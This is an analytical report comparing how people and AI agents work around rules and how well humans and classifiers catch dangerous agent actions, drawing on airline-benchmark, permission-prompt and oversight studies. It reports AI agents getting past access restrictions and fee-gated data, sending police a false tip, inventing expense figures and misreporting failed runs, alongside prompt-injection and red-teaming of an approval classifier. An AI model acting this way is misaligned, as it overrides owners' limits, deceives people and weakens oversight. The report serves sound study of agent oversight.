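Scanning every patient can do harm. A scanner taken into an infected patient's isolation room can become contaminated, and a plastic cover may stop it from working. Koppel and colleagues counted 703 overrides of patient scans in a month for reasons like this, including patients being away from the ward. If a hospital scored all 703 as failures, it would be measuring how badly its equipment suited the work.

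### A flight change that the test did not expect

AI developers have to make similar judgements about their agents. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents from the software company Sierra, gives an agent a written airline policy and a simulated customer. Anthropic described one of these cases when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A distressed customer wanted to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets customers with any ticket pay to move to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. The model's solution was to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The test scored this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal.

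It isn't obvious that this was a workaround, because definitions differ. Koppel and colleagues include actions that go against the intentions of a system's designers, which would cover this case because the test's designers intended the model to refuse. The Dutch researchers counted departures from the available protocols, which would seem to exclude it because each of the model's steps complied with the policy.

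A supervisor would probably judge an experienced airline employee's workaround by the rule's purpose. Basic economy is cheap partly because the customer gives up flexibility. If the rule exists to protect that bargain, a customer who pays the difference has bought the flexibility back, and the employee has made a sale and helped someone in trouble. If the airline wants to stop these customers from changing flights even when they pay more, the supervisor would be less pleased, but rewriting the policy would still make more sense than disciplining an employee who had followed it.

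The employee can also find out which kind of airline this is, because colleagues will have seen customers upgrade in order to change a flight and will know whether anyone objected. The model had only the text, which it read more carefully than the people who wrote the expected answer. The human baseline in this case was an imagined employee who refuses and is therefore stricter than the written policy.

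A reasonable argument for the stricter score is that a company handing thousands of conversations to an agent wants to know in advance what the agent will do, and an agent that is good at finding gaps in a policy will eventually find one that costs money. Anthropic acknowledged that, in other settings, this kind of ingenuity could count as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking is perhaps the closest an agent comes to breaking rules for personal gain. I would still score the flight change as a provisional success until the airline says what it wants.

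### Restrictions on other people's websites

A year later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less flattering examples, sorted into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

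Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the actions had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

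In both the airline case and these cases, the model looked for another route when the obvious one was closed. The difference is that the airline had agreed to the other route by writing the rule that allowed upgrades, whereas a website owner who charges for data has agreed only to let in people who pay.

People also get around restrictions, for instance by borrowing a colleague's password for a paid database. A company that wants to know whether an agent does this more often than its staff should count how often each stops at a restriction. But even if staff often got around restrictions, that wouldn't make the agent's behavior acceptable to the database's owner.

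In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026), but it had none. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

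Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

An invented tip is hard to defend as a workaround, because no legitimate task requires one. In Pennsylvania, a person who pretends to give the police information about a crime, knowing they have none, commits a misdemeanour. The harm was small mainly because the police had a working spam filter. Anthropic's oversight did not stop the tip, and for most of the summer nobody at the company could have corrected it or warned the police.

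### An agent that has only the written version

An agent can also fail because it relies too much on what people have written down. In March 2026, for example, an Amazon engineer's AI tool relied on an outdated wiki, though nobody was trying to get around a rule. Amazon called the tool "an agent" in the version of its statement that Roytburg quotes.

Experienced staff often know which wiki pages to distrust because they remember when the practice changed, but they rarely write this down. Unless a page carries a date or a warning, an agent that searches the wiki may give an abandoned instruction the same weight as a current one. A new employee could make the same mistake, but they also hear colleagues talk and can ask them.

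Amazon responded by updating its internal guidance, which helps until the practice changes again. It also conceded that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Last Week in AWS argues more bluntly that Amazon lacked the safeguards to stop one person with bad information from breaking so much. That criticism would apply equally if the advice had come from a colleague. People disagree about how much AI contributed to the wider run of outages. According to Roytburg, the *Financial Times* reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the previous year's third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents.

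Written procedures also have gaps. In the Dutch study, one hospital's instructions did not cover patients without a barcode, another's omitted half tablets, and a third's omitted patients who were asleep or away. Nurses can learn from one another what to do in these cases. An agent with only the instructions would have to guess or stop and ask.

If a company tried to solve this by telling the agent how its staff really work, someone would have to write the workarounds down, and a manager who saw the list would have to approve or ban each one. Many workarounds survive because nobody has forced that decision. Having the agent learn from old records could be worse. In the barcode logs, a scan of a door frame looks exactly like a scan of a patient, so the agent would learn nothing about the workaround or its risks.

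### Four tests

A company can score workarounds by staff and agents with the same four questions:

1. Does the workaround serve the rule's purpose? Someone has to state the purpose first, which is often the hardest part.
2. Would the accountable person accept it, knowing exactly what happened? This is whoever answers for the rule and for any harm, and it may be someone outside the company, such as the owner of a website. A manager who enjoys the faster results and avoids asking about them hasn't accepted anything.
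3. Is it visible and reversible? Other people should be able to notice it in time to undo it.
4. What happens when it is repeated thousands of times?

The last question can justify treating an agent more strictly than a person. Suppose a shortcut causes one serious mistake in 20,000 uses. A nurse who uses it 10,000 times a year will cause such a mistake about once every two years, and may reasonably come to think it is safe. An agent that uses it two million times a year will cause about 100 a year. Copies of one agent are also likely to share the same shortcut, whereas staff tend to have different ones.

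A workaround that fails either of the first two tests should count as a failure, even if nothing bad happened. One that passes both but is hidden, hard to undo or risky at scale needs explicit approval before anyone relies on it.

| Case | Serves the purpose? | Would the accountable person accept it? | Visible and reversible? | If repeated thousands of times | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse scans a copied barcode on a door frame | No; it doesn't show who is in the bed | Unlikely | No; the log looks normal | Some patients get another patient's medicine | Failure, partly the hospital's |
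| Nurse overrides the scanner for an isolated patient and checks the wristband by eye | Mostly | Probably | The override is visible, but the dose can't be undone | Unscanned doses become routine | Acceptable while the hospital finds a better scanner |
| Nurse keeps salbutamol at the nurses' station | It speeds up treatment but weakens security | Depends on the ward | Visible to colleagues and easy to stop | More medicines go missing | Needs a decision by the ward |
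| Claude upgrades a ticket, then changes the flight | Yes, if the rule exists to charge for flexibility | Probably, if the customer pays | Visible in the booking and usually reversible | The restriction may lose its force | Success, pending the airline's approval |
| Claude reaches data without the required token or fee | No | No | The owner may not notice, and nobody can undo the access | Owners lose control of their data | Failure |
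| Claude uses short links to get past its tool's limits | Probably not | No; Anthropic reported it as unintended | Only if someone examines the log | The limits stop working | Failure |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | No | Anthropic didn't notice for over two months | Real tips get lost among invented ones | Serious failure |
| Engineer follows advice based on an outdated wiki | Not a workaround | No, once the mistake is known | Only after the outage began | More outages from the same page | Error by the whole arrangement |

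Scale matters most in the flight change case. Suppose 5,000 basic economy customers a month want to change a flight, and an upgrade costs $60. If the agent offers them all the upgrade and they accept, the airline earns $300,000 a month and may well want to advertise the option. If customers can then move back to basic economy and get the $60 refunded, the airline earns nothing and its cheapest tickets become fully flexible. An employee who found this loophole might use it for a few desperate customers a year without anyone minding. An agent would offer it to everyone who asked, so the airline has to decide about refunds before it deploys the agent.

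## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

Until the airline has decided about refunds, it could have an employee approve each change the agent proposes. How much this protects the airline depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous or wrong actions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops. Ordinary records don't show the catch rate, because an approved dangerous action looks just like a safe one until something breaks. A company can measure it by safely planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and counting how many the reviewers notice.

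Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most plans in August 2026, a second AI model decides instead. This model, called a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks any actions it judges dangerous or unauthorised.

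### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

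The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier, given the same commands, stopped 937 (89.0%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. These figures are enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
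| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command needed approval from both the classifier and the person, the two together would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would stop six more commands, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point, while adding the classifier to a person would stop 800 more. If each session had 50 prompts, people would have to answer more than 52,000 prompts to stop those six commands.

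The testers were especially bad at spotting what the classifier missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands, but would have stopped about 16 at their overall rate of 13.6%. People and the classifier apparently had trouble with some of the same commands, so a company can't multiply their miss rates as if the checks were independent.

The catch rate also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier only flags commands, a person can still approve them. If people approved flagged commands as readily as the testers approved unflagged ones, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers had blocked, or 13.0%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a warning would make many people look harder. But a company that adds a human as a "final check" could easily catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier would alone.

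### Approval fatigue

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly answer the same kind of request stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

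Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

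Anthropic's data from real use fit this account, though some of them are weaker evidence than they seem. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but we can't judge reviewers by their approval rate unless we also know how many requests they should have refused. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A high approval rate can also occur without fatigue. OpenAI reports that its own automated approver for the coding agent Codex accepted 99.1% of the requests referred to it in a sample of internal work.

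Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and appears much less often than a request to run a command. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't mean that they would spot a dangerous one.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. 5% of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,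 and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

For those sessions, the counterfactual process is no human approval. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and people stopped 13.6% of them in sessions with prompts on, they would stop about 10% overall. The made-up figure for step-by-step approval in the online shop example, 6 out of 30 mistakes stopped, or 20%, now looks too high.

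Developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

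Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than others were (70% versus 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

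### People who expect trouble

Two smaller experiments found much higher human catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

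Each volunteer saw one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions with a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This reduced approvals to 24.2%. Each screen had only 20 volunteers, so the last improvement might be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that people approve many unsafe requests because they can't see what is wrong with them.

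In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving tasks such as email and payments, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance. Based on Yan's figures, people who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, and the automated reviewer stopped roughly 54%.

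| Experiment | Requests each person judged | Bad requests among them | Bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | Varied; more than 50 in some sessions | 1 seeded | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 18 | 7 | About 60% |

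The tasks, people and dangers differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, the participants who caught more had short lists to review, saw bad requests often and had no other task. Anthropic's testers were trying to code and saw one seeded command among many ordinary prompts, which is closer to how people use a coding agent. There is probably no single human catch rate for a company to look up, because the rate depends on how common dangerous actions are and what else the reviewer is doing.

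### Weaknesses in the comparison

The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked in a throwaway environment with none of their own code to lose, so they may reasonably have cared less about a command that would delete that environment. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The experiment could therefore understate or overstate how well people catch dangerous actions.

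The study may also have removed a real user's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant. A tester with an assigned task has fewer wishes of their own to compare with the agent's command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

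The experiment also doesn't compare how often people and the classifier block safe commands. A reviewer who blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The engineering post shows this trade-off in the classifier's two stages. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

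People make the same trade-off between stopping unsafe actions and allowing safe ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the screen that led to the fewest unsafe approvals refused 14.2% of safe requests, compared with 8.3% with the conventional prompt. In real use, Claude Code's users reject only about 3% of permission prompts, so wrongful refusals can't exceed that share of prompts. The classifier probably blocks less safe work than people do in the experiments, but a fair comparison would require measuring both on the same commands, and nobody has done that.

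Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done something rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

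Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions (invented numbers), serious harm would occur in about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Comparing the modes requires the number of sessions flagged in each and some idea of the harm that the safety systems missed.

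Users also choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval when the work is risky. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If they follow this advice, more of the manual sessions will involve live systems, where a mistake can reach level 7. An agent that only edits a prototype on someone's laptop can hardly do that much damage in either mode. The grading is also uncertain because a model judged both how bad the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. If it inferred requests more readily in one mode than in the other, the results could show a difference between the modes that didn't exist.

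Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask is a more attractive product. The company says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also wants it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. Willison fully accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

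Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions and never succeeded. The latest Claude models resisted almost as well without auto mode, where 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the automated check.

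*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), a fully independent evaluation, used harder cases. Its 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. The researchers judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

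None of these objections makes it likely that people clicking through prompts do better than the classifier on clearly dangerous commands. The difference between 143 and 937 is far too large to be due to chance, and the testers would have to be extremely unrepresentative to explain it.

### Clicking, careful review and peer review

The human baseline in Anthropic's experiment is a person clicking through permission prompts while doing other work. This baseline is fair for users who would otherwise do that, but it is too high for the quarter of sessions that started with the checks off and too low for a careful reviewer. Anthropic's engineering post similarly calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

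The experiment also didn't test human work under peer review. The approval missing from the Kiro outage would have come from a second person, whose role differed from that of the person doing the work. A colleague reviewing one finished change may read it far more carefully than a user reads the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. The 13.6% therefore doesn't measure how many of an engineer's own dangerous commands a colleague would stop. A company replacing engineers who work under real peer review would have to measure that rate separately.

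Peer reviewers may become less careful too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The same projects did not become more lenient toward changes written by people. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and agents improved during 2025, which could also have led to more approvals and fewer comments.

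Even at their most lenient, these reviewers approved in fewer than half of their reviews, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This suggests that reviewing a finished change is a different activity from answering a permission prompt, and that we shouldn't apply a result for one to the other. We can't tell from the difference how often peer reviewers catch dangerous changes, because they also withhold approval over style or missing tests.

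The baseline is also changing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. For a new customer, the realistic alternative to a new form of oversight is therefore auto mode's classifier. A vendor that advertises its product as better than manual approval is comparing it with a practice that fewer people follow each month.

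### Oversight without prompts

Developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts or after it finishes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

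A limit can be a simple list of files that the agent must never delete. Like the limit AWS built into its server-removal tool after the S3 outage, it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers restrict what their agents can access. But limits work only if people commit to them. Yan's participants could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which returned most decisions to the prompts that the rules were supposed to replace. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreach, less than the participants who were asked to approve each action. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

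Planning with an agent lets people use their judgement before much of the work is done. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted designs with the agent, corrected them, and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to let the agent make every decision, because its decisions were inconsistent across different parts of a project. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that many users take planning seriously.

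Few of the interviewed developers watched the agent closely while it worked. They mostly gave it small tasks, so they could wait for the result. But 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, and 69.2% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt or redirect it. The interviewed developers may have had shorter tasks, or people may count an occasional glance as watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more. Users who refuse few prompts can therefore still be supervising the agent.

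The interviewed developers discussed reviewing afterwards more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line of serious code. Others assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. The shortcuts may be necessary, but they can still miss important errors. For instance, tests that the agent wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Review also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do, as opposed to the code the agents produce.

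*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test at a computational biology laboratory in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

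Passi (who also worked on the interview study) and Singh argue that approval prompts provide only nominal oversight unless people understand the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to change it. Without these, people can approve an action without evaluating it, just as a second signature in a hospital can be given without a second check. In the fly case, a prompt before each command would probably not have helped even an attentive reviewer, because no single command was dangerous. Finding the mistake took time, a record of the agent's steps and someone who knew how to do the analysis. That expertise becomes harder to find if people lose it by leaving such work to agents.

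## The human comparisons inside agent benchmarks

The fruit fly test scored the agent's answer but not its method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. When its designers decide what counts as a pass, they usually choose a human baseline, even if they never measure a person's performance. A company choosing an agent often sees benchmark scores before any other evidence, so it needs to know which baseline each score is based on.

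### Tests built on written procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), built by Amazon researchers, tests whether agents can follow standard operating procedures. It contains 1,811 tasks in ten kinds of work, such as registering patients and classifying dangerous goods. An AI model wrote the procedures and the data, and human experts checked them. An agent succeeds if its answer matches the one that follows from the procedure. The two agents tested, both running on a 2024 model, succeeded on 27% and 48% of tasks on average.

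The baseline here is purely work-as-imagined, since nobody has ever worked by these procedures. The researchers knew that real procedures are messier. They cite a clinic's instructions that tell staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate places without explaining how to do it or why to do it twice, which experienced staff would probably know. To imitate such documents, they added irrelevant detail and outdated alternatives to their own.

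Three experts also rated how hard the procedures were. Their ratings barely correlated with the agents' success, and both agents failed every task in patient registration, which the experts had rated the easiest. Ten procedures are too few to prove much, but a manager should hesitate to assume that an agent can do whatever a new employee finds easy.

A similarly named benchmark, SOPBench, is stricter about how an agent reaches its answer. Originally titled *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), it has 663 tasks in settings such as a bank and a driver licensing office. In one task, a user asks for a driving test. The agent may book it only if the user is old enough, has passed the knowledge test and wants a slot that is free. Separate software, with the same rules written as code, checks whether the rules allowed the agent's action, whether the office's records end up correct, and whether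 the agent looked up everything it had to before acting. The agent must pass all three checks.

| User, and what the agent does | Action allowed? | Records correct? | Lookups made? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible 17-year-old; agent looks everything up, then books | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Eligible 17-year-old; agent books at once | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| 15-year-old; agent looks up the age and refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
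| 15-year-old; agent looks everything up, then books anyway | No | No | Yes | Fail |

A clerk who remembered the 17-year-old from last week and booked the test without opening the file would also fail. The Sydney nurses would fail almost every mandatory double-check by this standard. The strictness is reasonable, because an agent that guesses will eventually book a test for a 15-year-old. But a manager who treats the failure rate as the share of wrong bookings will overestimate how many bookings are wrong. Li and colleagues found that skipped or misordered steps were the most common type of error.

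τ-bench, the predecessor of the test in the airline case, mainly compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. An agent that booked the eligible 17-year-old without looking anything up could therefore pass a τ-bench version of this task. Both benchmarks take the written policy as the standard, but only SOPBench requires the agent to show that it followed the steps.

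### Experts, employees and contractors

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, compares finished products. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, set tasks based on their own work and supplied solutions. Other professionals then compared each solution with a model's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time produced work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

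This baseline is a real person's work, but it probably isn't typical of what they produce. The tasks and solutions went through several rounds of review, so the expert's solution may be better than what they would send a client when busy. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A model that wins 90% of comparisons but makes a dangerous error in the other 10% could be much worse for a company than a person whose work is always slightly less polished.

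Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judges AI agents by the standard it expects of its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best models met 65% of the requirements, and every result would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

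A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, with newer models, still none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company using the index to choose between them would have missed a large difference in performance on this work.

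Epoch's standard is demanding in two ways. It describes what the group expects, which may differ from what its employees manage in a first draft. The task list also excludes work that AI already does well enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Excluding such tasks is sensible if the aim is to track what AI still can't do well enough, but it lowers the average score and makes it more likely that no model passes any task. The result also depends on which person the models are compared with. When two Claude models analysed a data centre, they reached the level of a contractor but not that of an employee.

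METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR also timed people on a few software problems from its own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR concluded that its estimates are better understood as reflecting how long the work would take someone who knows little about the project.

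Suppose a model has a time horizon of three hours, measured with contractors. If the same ratio holds at a company, its own maintainers would need only 10 to 36 minutes for a three-hour task. Three hours is the relevant figure if the company would otherwise hire a contractor. If it would otherwise ask the engineer who wrote the code, the agent saves far less time, and reviewing its work could easily take longer than the 10 minutes the engineer might need to do the task.

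### Forty-eight people, four agents and sixteen tasks

These scores don't show how people and agents do the same job. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded both at work. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, which included checking attendance records, extracting expenses from scanned bills and designing a logo. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

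The raw recordings were hard to compare. Even after the researchers had merged repeated keystrokes, a person took an average of 981 actions per task and an agent 34. They turned both into workflows, or sequences of meaningful steps:

1. Software recorded each person's mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots. The agents' logs supplied similar information.
2. A program cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, such as when someone switched from a browser to a spreadsheet.
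3. A language model rejoined neighbouring pieces that belonged to the same activity, described the goal of each, and grouped small steps into larger ones.
4. For each pair of workers, a model matched steps that had the same purpose, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

On average, a person and an agent matched on 74.6% of steps, compared with 83.5% for two people. Part of the gap was due to some agents getting stuck early. Agents that reached the end matched people who worked without AI on 84.4% of steps, so they broke the job down much as another person would.

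The people and the agents carried out the steps very differently. The people used spreadsheets, slide editors and design tools, while the agents wrote programs for almost everything, even the logo. At the next level of detail, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of the time with those of people who also programmed and 7.1% of the time with those of people who didn't. This affects oversight, because a person who edits a slide by hand sees each change as they make it, but when a program makes the slide, someone has to open the file to find out whether it worked.

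The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. One agent couldn't read the scanned bills, so it put plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without saying it had invented them. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched for other versions online. People sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, which none of the agents did.

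On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures leave out the cost of checking and repair. If, for illustration, half of the Claude version's results were wrong and a freelancer had to redo them, the average cost would be $2.39 plus $12.40, or about $14.80 per task. The company could then spend up to $10 per task on checking before the agent cost more than the freelancer. The checks would also have to find the errors, including invented expenses that look correct.

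The freelancers who formed the human baseline in this study could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower. The second figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only about three recordings. A company measuring its current process should expect to find that its staff already use AI, so comparing an agent with unaided staff may mean comparing it with a process the company no longer uses.

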